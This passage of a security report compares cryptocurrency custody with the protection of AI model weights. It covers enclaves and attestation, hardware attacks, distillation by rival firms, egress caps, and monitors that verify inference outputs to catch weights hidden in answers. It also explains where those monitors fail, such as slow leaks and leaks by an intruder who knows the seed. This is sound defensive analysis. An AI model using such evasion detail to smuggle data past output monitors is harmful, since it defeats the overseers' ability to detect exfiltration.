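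The MPC and FHE systems of Ma, Fan and their colleagues also require more trust in the servers than is usual in cryptocurrency custody. They assume that every server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. The BitForge and TSSHOCK attacks on split signing keys involve a participant who breaks the protocol. MPC also needs different parties to control the two servers, because anyone who controlled both could recover the weights. Separating the servers slows the calculation. Ma and colleagues estimate that a BERT-base calculation that takes 1.1 seconds on their test hardware would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one.

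Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster, however. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cited a time of several minutes for one encrypted pass through a model with about 100 million parameters. Less than a year later, You and colleagues ran BERT-base, which is about that size, in 15 seconds on one H100. If inference with encrypted weights became fast enough to be practical, a quorum could hold the decryption key in shares and jointly decrypt each answer without decrypting the weights. This would closely resemble threshold signing. But even after a further hundredfold speedup, encrypted inference on an eight-billion-parameter model would be about 200 times slower than ordinary inference. For now, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes protected hardware as the only pragmatic way to protect a language model while it runs.

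### Decrypting inside protected hardware

Confidential computing accepts that the weights have to be decrypted and tries to control where this happens. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key service holds the key to the encrypted weights and releases it only to an enclave that runs an approved program. The process has six steps:

1. The company encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage, where they are useless without the key.
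2. A server starts an enclave with the program that will load and run the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code.
3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation containing the fingerprint, signed by the hardware. It includes a one-time public key that the enclave has just generated.
4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If both are in order, it encrypts the weights' key with the one-time public key, so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it back.
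5. The enclave decrypts the weights. In the most protective version, this happens inside the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. Otherwise an enclave on the server's main processor decrypts them and encrypts them again for the journey to the accelerator.
6. The accelerator runs the model on plain weights in its own memory and encrypts the results before sending them out.

A quorum could be added at step 4, where the key service could require several people's approval before it releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. They call this "cold", as custodians do.

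The hardware matters because encryption alone protects only a stored file. Zhu and colleagues designed a format that encrypts each of a model's matrices under its own key, and a key broker can withhold keys from users who do not meet the owner's conditions. But an authorised user can decrypt the weights with ordinary software on an ordinary computer, and anyone who controls that computer can then copy them.

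How well a quorum protects the weights also depends on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account there can edit the access policy and approve themselves. Bybit's attacker likewise changed the rules instead of stealing a key. Running the service on the company's own machines avoids this problem, but the company then has to build it securely.

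A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and keep it there. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. No person would then hold a share of the key, so a quorum would have to control something else, such as which programs may run in the enclave.

### Weaknesses of the hardware

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If an attacker alters the program before the company approves its fingerprint, the altered version passes every later check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider the computers that build the program a very attractive target. One defence is a reproducible build, in which separate parties compile the same source code and compare the results.

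Once the program is running, the plain weights are in the accelerator. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues accepts that sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation". It therefore asks for tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory as well as around the part that stores keys. The draft also identifies three gaps in current products:

- Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. The draft would have the accelerator control both, so that a compromised server could not interfere.
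- Manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.
- Accelerators do not prevent "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines permitted operations to get the weights out.

To illustrate the third gap, suppose an accelerator will multiply any list of numbers by a weight matrix and return the result. An intruder who controls the server sends a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and gets back one row of the matrix. By repeating this with the 1 in each position, the intruder obtains the whole matrix, even though every multiplication was allowed. The draft suggests having the accelerator's built-in software enforce an approved sequence of operations. Another option is to fuse operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. The draft doesn't settle whether either approach is feasible for training and inference, or whether suitable accelerators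 will be available in time.

In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could insert an inexpensive device between its processor and memory and observe the encrypted traffic. In some cases they recovered the secret keys that the processor uses to sign attestations. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, worked on recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. It also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on those processors.

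An attacker with a stolen attestation key can deceive a quorum much as the falsified web page deceived Bybit's signers. The attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave running the approved program. Each holder would see a valid attestation, approve the release and send the key to the thief. To catch this, the holders would need separate evidence, such as a record of which machine is in which rack and who has been near it.

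The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues discuss would close some of these gaps by removing most of what an attacker could misuse. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its chip would write the weights once into a dedicated memory. Only fixed paths that cannot carry weights out would connect this memory to the one for prompts and replies. A separate monitor would look for invalid operations. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%, compared with a thousandfold slowdown for MPC.

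Leading firms expect to need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against state attackers, and that is only one component of the module. The finished module would still send out the model's replies, which a thief could collect to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open problem. A hardware security module for signing keys does not have this problem, because a properly made signature reveals nothing useful about the key.

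### Dividing the model between participants

Another approach is to give each participant some of the layers in plain form, so that nobody has them all. The first participant runs the early layers and passes the results to the second, and so on. This has far less overhead than MPC because each participant does ordinary arithmetic. But a thief could collect the parts one at a time and join them together.

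In 2025, Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training models across many separate owners' computers, published a method called unextractable protocol models in response to this problem. It keeps changing the parts of the model so that parts copied at different times do not fit together. For example, a model might multiply its input by 6 in the first part and by 4 in the second, for a total of 24. The participants then double the first number and halve the second to get 12 and 2, which still multiply to 24. But a thief who copied the first part before the change and the second part after it has 6 and 2, which multiply to 12. The real system makes these changes with random matrices at the boundaries between participants.

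Pluralis tested the method on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. Changing the parts every 30 seconds made inference about 3% slower and used about 10% more GPU memory. A thief could repair a mismatched set of parts with further training, but in Pluralis's experiments this took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. Chainflip rotated its validators for a similar reason.

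The protection works only if no attacker copies all the parts between two changes. That is plausible when the participants are strangers with separate computers, as Pluralis intends, but much less plausible inside one company, where an administrator may be able to reach every machine within the same half-minute. Multichain's separate servers had the same weakness. Large models already run across many accelerators in one data centre, but this division offers little protection against someone who controls the data centre.

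Unlike a 3-of-5 quorum, this arrangement needs every part, so the model stops if one participant goes offline, unless someone else has a copy of the same layers. Each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal those layers from, and each participant can read its own layers. The method might still suit a few companies that want to run a model jointly without any of them being able to take the whole model, but Pluralis's results come from models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones.

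### What each quorum controls

A signing quorum takes part in every use of the key. Even Binance's attackers had to send the signing service an order for each signature, and stricter automatic checks could have blocked any of those orders.

A decryption quorum controls only the release of the weights, and the machine that receives them may then serve users for weeks. If an intruder breaks in on the second day, it makes no difference whether the release needed two approvals or seven. The key holders could require machines to erase the weights and request approval again every day, but any copy a thief had already made would keep working.

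A larger quorum therefore makes it harder to decrypt the weights on an unauthorized machine. It does not protect the weights on authorized machines, and a company with many users needs many of these. The safety of the weights there depends on the enclave and on how hard it is to move them out of the data centre.

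## Is taking model weights out slower than stealing coins?

An intruder who reaches a machine with decrypted weights in its memory still has to copy them out of the data centre. This should be slower than emptying a wallet for two reasons. A thief can take all the coins by using a signing key once, but running a model doesn't give an intruder its weights. The weights are also very large, so a company can limit how fast anyone can copy them out.

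### What one use is worth

Binance's attackers never had the exchange's keys, but one signed delegation let them take $2.53 billion from a single wallet. Someone who took over an AI company's serving system in the same way could query the model, getting one answer per query. A single answer might still do harm, for instance by helping the intruder break into another company. But the intruder would have to keep sending queries to get more answers, and would lose access once the company shut them out.

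Custodians can narrow this difference with spending limits like those Trail of Bits recommends. If a wallet's rules capped each transfer at $1 million, a thief would need 2,530 signatures to take what Binance 14 lost in one transaction. An AI company has a similar limit by default, because a model can generate only so much text at a time.

### Copying a model through its answers

However, a developer can make a rough copy of a stronger model by training another model on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but rivals can also distill a company's model by posing as ordinary customers.

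Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was doing this, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to that model.

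In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and software that switched to another route when one was blocked.

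Parts of the advisory are weaker than others. The agencies judge that the Chinese government probably knew, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of them. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called similar White House claims in April "pure slander". The overall scale is easier to believe because Anthropic counted millions of exchanges for just three of the companies, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

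A distiller gains skill at the kinds of task it asked about. The agencies mention reasoning, software engineering and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Answers that include the model's reasoning are more useful than bare results because they show the method. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained a model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of the reasoning. Part of each score must reflect what the model could already do, but hiding the full reasoning clearly reduced what the copy learned without making copying useless.

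The distiller gets an imitation of the model rather than its weights, and needs a capable model to start from and computing power to train it. The imitation may be weak in areas where the distiller asked few questions, whereas a thief with the real weights would have every ability of the original from the start. The original's safeguards probably don't carry over either. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack them, which is part of why it considers the practice dangerous.

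Defending against distillation means restricting customers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The measures include tighter control over who can read the model's reasoning and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. As 许 reports, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Anthropic still charges for them, and some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

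The three agencies suggest going further by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld notes that the company would not tell the account holder, who could otherwise find a way around it. However, a large business customer, or a researcher running thousands of test questions, can look much like a distiller.

An intruder inside the serving system would have an easier time than any of these customers, because they might be able to read the full reasoning and avoid the account checks. Controlling the system is therefore more useful to a thief than it sounds, given that it produces only one answer at a time, but it still isn't the same as having the model.

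### How long two terabytes take

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in two bytes, for a total of two terabytes. If the company caps outgoing data at 10 megabytes a second, copying the model out takes about 2.3 days. Halving the cap doubles the time, but no such cap is useful against the theft of a cryptocurrency key.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 TB of weights | Time for a 32-byte key |
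|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 3 millionths of a second |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 32 millionths of a second |
| 10 kB/s | About 6 years | 3 thousandths of a second |

Compression shortens these times: at one bit per parameter, the thief would need about 145 days at 10 kB/s.

A cap of this kind is called an egress limit. Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the places where Anthropic keeps weights, and can block traffic that uses unusually high bandwidth. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

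The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies less on detecting intruders. It puts every system that needs direct access to the weights into a "weight enclave", which here means a separate part of the network inside one building, not a sealed-off part of a processor. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave. An intruder with an administrator's password, a hidden program or a way to disguise weights as ordinary answers still has to send the weights out over the same connection. If 10 gigabytes leave over it in a month, the intruder has taken at most 10 gigabytes that way, even if nobody noticed.

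The cap has to be enforced in hardware because an intruder who controlled a server could raise a limit set in its software.

The times in the table assume a single copy behind a single cap. If a company runs the model at ten sites, each with a 10 MB/s cap, an intruder who can reach all ten could copy a different tenth from each and finish in under six hours. A thief also may not need every weight, since further training might repair an incomplete copy. The company therefore has to consider all its sites when it sets the cap, much as a custodian has to ask whether one break-in reaches several key holders.

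### What a tight cap costs

Egress limits work only if the model is much larger than the answers it has to send out. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls where it fails. A popular service can come close to that point. A service that sends 1,000 answers a second, each 700 tokens long, would send 2.8 MB/s of plain text at about four bytes a token. A thief who could use all of that allowance would have the two-terabyte model in about eight days. A cap of 10 kB/s would stretch the theft to about six years but allow only three or four answers a second.

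The SL5 draft avoids much of this conflict by not serving the public from its most protected network, which has no outside connections. Its main intended user is a company whose models are close to automating AI research, and much of that research can stay inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave and removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave. The strongest model could also send out only a general plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could work out the details.

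A bandwidth cap would hinder training more, because data centres that train one model together usually exchange updates with roughly one number for each weight. A single full exchange can therefore be as large as the model, and an exchange that size would take more than three weeks at 1 MB/s. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the rule may make training across distant sites infeasible.

Companies could also compress the model's answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tried several methods, which they proposed partly as a way to tighten egress limits. Their lossless method, which preserves every word, has a small language model at each end of the connection predict the next token. A token with a predicted chance of one half takes one bit to send, one with a chance of one quarter takes two, and an obvious one takes almost none. Normally, a token's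 number in the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. On real chatbot conversations, an ordinary small model cut this to 18%, and versions tuned to particular topics cut it to 9%, or about 1.5 bits a token.

Another method doesn't preserve the exact wording. The large model first rewrites its answer as briefly as it can, and the small model then compresses the rewrite. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced answers to 3.9% of their original size, or 3.4% when the system made ten rewrites and kept the smallest.

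The most extreme method sends only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model, sits outside the protected network and Claude Opus, a large one, sits inside:

1. Haiku drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is right.
2. An identical copy of Haiku inside the network produces the same draft and questions, so nobody has to send them in.
3. Opus answers the questions, and only the ten answers leave.
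4. Haiku uses them to revise its draft.

The security gain is easiest to see in the imagined service that gives 1,000 answers a second. The figures below apply the measured ratios to 700-token answers. However, the tests covered different kinds of text, and a real service would need spare capacity for busy periods.

| What leaves the network | Size of one answer | Cap needed | Time to take 2 TB at that cap |
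|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2,800 bytes | 2.8 MB/s | 8 days |
| Losslessly compressed text | 130 bytes | 130 kB/s | 6 months |
| A compressed short rewrite | 57 bytes | 57 kB/s | 13 months |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1.25 bytes | 1.25 kB/s | 51 years |

The last row is the least convincing. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, the ten answers led Haiku to a correct solution 23% to 72% of the time on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from just 12 problems, and Opus could see the correct solution when it answered, which it could not in ordinary use.

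Haiku often did about as well when it answered its own questions as when Opus answered them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it recovered 7.9% with Opus's help and 6.5% without. On competition mathematics, it did worse with Opus's help. Much of the improvement seems to have come from checking the draft, and little from the ten bits.

Lossless compression looks more useful, and cutting the cap to about a twentieth of its plain-text level would be a large gain. But the models at both ends must make exactly the same predictions, and small differences between chips can cause mismatches. A single mismatch can garble the rest of the answer.

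Compression also helps an intruder who wants a model's answers to train another model. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged 700 tokens, their answers would fill about 45 gigabytes, roughly 1/45 of the size of the weights. A 10 kB/s cap could delay theft of the weights for years, but an intruder could get the answers out in 52 days as plain text, or in under three days with the lossless method. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would let such an intruder take more information per bit.

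### When the thief needs only the key

This section has so far treated the large file and the secret as the same thing. Encryption separates them, which can undo the advantage of size. None of the sources discussed here works through this danger, so the argument that follows is an inference from their designs.

A company that has encrypted its weights may reasonably treat the encrypted copies as harmless and keep them in ordinary storage, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. It might also keep some as backups or send them to cloud providers in other countries. Few of these places would have a 10 kB/s cap, because that would defeat the purpose of keeping copies there. A thief who got into one could download two terabytes in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

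The thief then needs only the 32-byte decryption key. Every cap in the tables above would let it through in a fraction of a second. Even the connection that carries only yes-or-no answers would leak it in 26 replies of ten bits each.

At this point the AI company, like a cryptocurrency custodian, has to guard a very small secret. But threshold signing can't help, because every machine that decrypts the weights needs the whole key.

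The thief can also take the two parts at different times, perhaps copying the encrypted weights this year and finding the key next year. Re-encrypting the company's own files with a new key would not protect the stolen copy, because the old key would still decrypt it unless the company had destroyed every copy of that key.

The company can reduce the risk in several ways. It can put the encrypted copies behind the same egress limit as the plain weights, though it could then no longer send them quickly between sites. It can encrypt each site's copy under a different key, so that a key stolen from one site cannot decrypt a copy taken from another. It can also keep keys where an intruder on the server cannot read them. The SL5 draft calls for each AI chip to have its own secure key store that the surrounding server cannot access.

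Physical media bypass the cap. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and a person who carries a full one out of the building in an hour has moved data at about 560 MB/s, 56 times the highest cap in the first table. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want interlocking doors at the entrances, no wireless devices inside and at least two people present in the protected areas.

Yet their own rules also send drives off site, because any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. They raise the idea of training one model at several sites by exchanging drives once a day. Couriers would then carry encrypted model data between buildings, and its secrecy in transit would depend on keys small enough to be sent out under any cap.

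## How would anyone know that model weights had been stolen?

If an egress limit stretches a theft to six months, the company has six months to notice it. Some of the largest cryptocurrency thefts went unnoticed for days, and others for years, even though every transfer of coins appears on a public ledger, usually within minutes.

### What a public ledger reveals

In a typical theft of coins, someone gets hold of the key, the coins move, and somebody realises that the owner never meant them to move. These events can be far apart in time, and only the movement of the coins is automatically public.

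Anyone could have looked up the two withdrawals that emptied Ronin's bridge. But according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, Sky Mavis took six days to notice them, and did so only because a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The company later admitted in Ronin's *Back to Building* that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

The theft from Mt. Gox, then the world's largest bitcoin exchange, lasted about two years. *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017), by the independent investigators WizSec, reports that in September 2011 someone copied the file that held the exchange's hot wallet keys. The copying left no record on the ledger. The thief then emptied the wallet repeatedly as customers deposited more coins, and had taken about 630,000 bitcoin by mid-2013. The exchange collapsed in early 2014. The Department of Justice's *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency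 Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another* alleges a slightly larger theft of about 647,000 bitcoin, continuing until at least May 2014.

All those transfers were public, but outsiders did not know which addresses belonged to Mt. Gox or how many coins it owed its customers. *The missing MtGox bitcoins* (Nilsson, 2015) worked out both. The exchange's bankruptcy trustee would not release its addresses, so Nilsson's team matched leaked records of deposits and withdrawals to transfers on the ledger, then looked for other addresses that spent coins together with these. They found more than two million addresses, which by the end of 2011 held several hundred thousand fewer bitcoin than they should have.

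Mt. Gox had its own records and could have made the same comparison on any day. Nilsson thinks its staff may instead have kept refilling the hot wallet from cold storage without checking where the coins were going. The exchange's software mistook some of the thief's transfers for deposits and, by WizSec's estimate, credited customers with about 40,000 bitcoin that they had never paid in.

LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin-mining business, seems to have noticed its loss within days but told nobody. The blockchain analysis firm Arkham (2025) reported that someone had taken 127,426 bitcoin from LuBian in December 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion. The main theft was on 28 December, and LuBian moved its remaining coins to new wallets on the 31st. It also sent the thief 1,516 transactions with a message asking for the money back. The messages were on the public ledger, but Arkham was the first to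 report the theft, in August 2025, more than four and a half years later.

Arkham suspects that LuBian created its keys with a weak method that let the thief guess them. If so, nobody copied anything from LuBian's computers, and better monitoring of those computers would not have helped.

Buyers of tampered Ledger hardware wallets, devices meant to keep keys offline, had no way to see the copying either. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* (October 2026) reported that users of more than 300 tampered devices had lost between $86 million and $93 million. Researchers who opened affected devices found an extra chip and antenna, which captured the wallet's seed phrase (a list of words from which anyone can recreate its keys) and sent it to the thieves over a mobile network. A thief who collects hundreds of seed phrases has a reason to wait before using any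 of them, because emptying one wallet may alert the owners of the others. It is unclear how long these thieves waited.

| Theft | When the thief got the keys | When the coins moved | When the victim noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | By 23 March 2022 | 23 March 2022 | 29 March 2022 | 29 March 2022 |
| Mt. Gox | September 2011 | Mostly from September 2011 to mid-2013 | Unclear | Early 2014 |
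| LuBian | By 28 December 2020 | 28–29 December 2020 | Apparently by 31 December 2020 | August 2025 |
| Tampered Ledgers | Unclear | By October 2026 | Unclear | October 2026 |

Outsiders can also spot stolen money on the ledger without knowing whose it is. On 2 November 2026, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT wrote that an unnamed "EU entity" had lost $106 million from accounts at several exchanges. The next day he reported another $27 million in losses and suggested that a large financial institution was covering up a theft. On 4 November, the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa confirmed an attack (Muncaster, 2026, *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa Targeted in Reported $133m Heist*).

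In the bank's version of events, which does not involve a stolen signing key, attackers got in through a service provider, sent money from the bank's own account to other banks, and may then have converted it to cryptocurrency. ZachXBT therefore probably saw the thieves laundering the money, not taking it. The bank said it was too early to confirm the amount. Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa a récupéré "une partie" des 100 millions d'euros dérobés* (2026) put it at more than €100 million.

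### A copy that nobody sees

A thief has to move stolen coins to spend them, which leaves a public record. Someone who copies model weights does not have to leave such a record, because the original file stays in place, the company's service keeps running, and the thief can run the copy on private computers. A rival company or an intelligence agency would also get more out of the model if its owner did not know about the theft, because the owner would have no reason to investigate or tighten security.

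The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, gives some idea of how long copying can go undetected. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, and he continued for about a year without Google noticing. The company first questioned him in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

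Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. It then searched its network logs and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files were documents about hardware and software, not model weights, and would have been much easier to move than terabytes of data. But Google had the evidence in its logs all along and looked for it only after Ding attracted attention in other ways. If he had stopped in 2023 and kept quiet about his start-up, Google might never have looked.

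The best-known leaks of model weights were discovered because someone posted the weights publicly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and about a week later the weights appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a service. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older Mistral model. In both cases the weights probably came from someone who had permission to have them.

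As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a thief taking the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from the company that trained it. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a spy who keeps a stolen model private doesn't reveal the theft as someone who posts it does. We can therefore learn little from known leaks about the state attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

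### Checking the traffic

A company that cannot rely on the thief being careless has to detect the act of copying. One way is to compare the amount of data leaving the system with the amount that should be leaving. The imagined service from the previous section, which sends 1,000 answers a second, produces about 242 gigabytes of text a day. If the company can account for its traffic to within 1%, a thief could take about 2.4 gigabytes a day unnoticed. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take more than two years.

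A check on traffic volume would miss an intruder who hid pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, because the volume would look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether each answer is the one the model should have given.

Although language models choose their words partly at random, a second, trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed can work out what the server should have sent and compare it with what the server did send. The seed is a starting value that determines the whole sequence of random numbers. Suppose a model gives "cat" a 60% chance of being the next word, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. Under one common method, a random number below 0.6 produces "cat", one between 0.6 and 0.9 produces "dog", and anything higher produces "fox". If the seed gives 0.72, the next word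 has to be "dog".

The check takes less computing time than producing the answer did, because the trusted computer already has the full text and can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. This typically gives three to ten times the throughput.

Honest servers sometimes fail the check, however, because different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently. If the random number is 0.6001, a tiny change in the probability of "cat" is enough to replace "dog" with "cat". A mismatch at 0.72 would be much harder to explain by rounding. Rinberg and colleagues therefore score each token by how plausible it is given normal rounding differences.

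The method was tested on several open models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, it limited an intruder to using less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to carry stolen information. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

False alarms are a problem at this scale. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The imagined service sends 86 million answers a day, so even if the lower rate applied to whole answers, there would be about 8,600 false alarms a day. Staff could not investigate each one as a possible theft.

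### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with this by combining evidence from many answers. Their monitor first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches at each level of suspiciousness. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after a suspicious answer and falls after a normal one. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200.

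Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 2.8 after each suspicious answer and by 0.8 after each normal one. When all answers are honest, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If an intruder makes every other answer suspicious, each pair of answers multiplies the score by 2.8 × 0.8 = 2.24, and it passes 200 after about 13 answers.

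The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and adjusts the multipliers as it goes. It used 250 honest answers from each model for calibration. If later traffic resembles the calibration traffic, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. A new kind of customer or an update to the serving software could change the traffic enough that the company would have to recalibrate.

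Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, using simulated streams of 250 answers. In every stream, it caught an intruder who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and it raised no false alarms. The detector from the 2025 paper missed this attack and raised an alarm on every honest stream. But that detector came without a rule for combining flags over time, so in this test it raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. A more forgiving rule would have produced fewer false alarms.

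The monitor was less consistent against an intruder who knew the seed and leaked data more slowly. On Qwen3-32B, it caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every stream, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught nothing, even at 0.030 bits per token, the highest rate tested on that model. Copies of that model that weren't leaking data differed from each other more often, which made the leak harder to distinguish from normal variation.

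A leak that slow would still be a poor way to steal a model. An intruder who used every answer from the imagined service would need about 24 years to extract two terabytes at 0.030 bits per token, or around 18 months if the weights were first compressed to one bit per parameter. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks could still carry small secrets. A 32-byte decryption key would take only about 12 answers of 700 tokens each, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need nothing else.

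Checking answers also cannot detect weights that leave by another route, such as a stolen backup or a drive in someone's bag. Rinberg and colleagues exclude one further case, in which the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The trusted computer would then produce the same answer, so the check would detect nothing.

### Decoys and fingerprints

Decoys can help with some of the other routes. A decoy is a file that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so anyone who opens it is worth investigating. Suppose a company puts 5 decoys among 95 real files and an intruder opens 20 of the 100 at random. The intruder has about a 68% chance of opening at least one decoy, or about 90% if 10 of the 100 files are decoys.

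Intruders do not choose files at random. Decoys are least likely to catch employees who know which file holds the current model, because those employees have no need to look around. Decoys also have to look real to an intruder without confusing the staff who work with the real files, or the company will spend its time investigating false alarms set off by its own engineers.

Custodians can do something similar with a small amount of real money. If they put the key to a little-used wallet next to their important keys, a thief who copies them all may try the small wallet first, and the ledger will show the transfer. This depends on the thief being impatient. The weights themselves have no equivalent, although a company could leave a fake password beside them and watch for anyone trying to use it.

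A fingerprint works later, once the company finds a model that might be a copy. Before releasing or deploying its own model, the company trains it to give particular answers to secret questions. It can then put those questions to the suspect model. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each expected answer, its chance of getting ten out of ten right by luck would be 1 in 100 billion billion.

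Nasery and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without making it noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, and found that fingerprints could survive further training. A large supply is useful because asking a secret question may give it away. The company can also put different fingerprints in different copies to find out which one leaked. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked Miqu model had a watermark, a hidden identifying mark.

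The company cannot use fingerprints to find a stolen copy that the thief never lets outsiders use. Fingerprints are better suited to proving where a public model came from than to discovering espionage.

### How much to infer from silence

The more likely a company is to detect a theft, the more reassuring it is to find none. Suppose thieves have stolen weights from 200 of 1,000 companies, so that each company has a 20% chance of being a victim before anyone checks. If detection catches 30% of thefts and raises no false alarms, it finds 60 of the 200. The other 940 companies find nothing, but 140 of them are victims. A company that finds nothing therefore still has a 140 in 940, or about 15%, chance of having had its weights stolen, which is not much lower than the original 20%.

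If detection catches 99% of thefts, only 2 of the 802 companies that have found nothing are victims, so the chance that such a company has been robbed falls to about 0.25%. The 20% theft rate is invented, and no public evidence establishes the real rate. The tests of output checking don't supply a detection rate to use here either, because they cover only one way of taking weights and use simulated attackers.

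Outsiders have less evidence than the company does, because they hear about a theft only if the company detects and discloses it. Suppose that companies detect 99% of thefts but disclose only 30% of those they detect. The public then learns of just under 30% of thefts. A company that detects no theft can be reassured, but outsiders who hear of none must again put the chance that it has lost its weights at 15%.

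### Learning from other people's losses

Cryptocurrency victims can also keep quiet, as LuBian did, but they cannot remove the transfers from the ledger. Arkham reconstructed that theft without an admission from either side, and Nilsson traced much of the Mt. Gox loss after the trustee had refused to help. The ledger rarely shows how a thief got in, so other custodians still depend on victims to tell them. But they can learn that a theft took place, estimate its size and ask the victim for an explanation.

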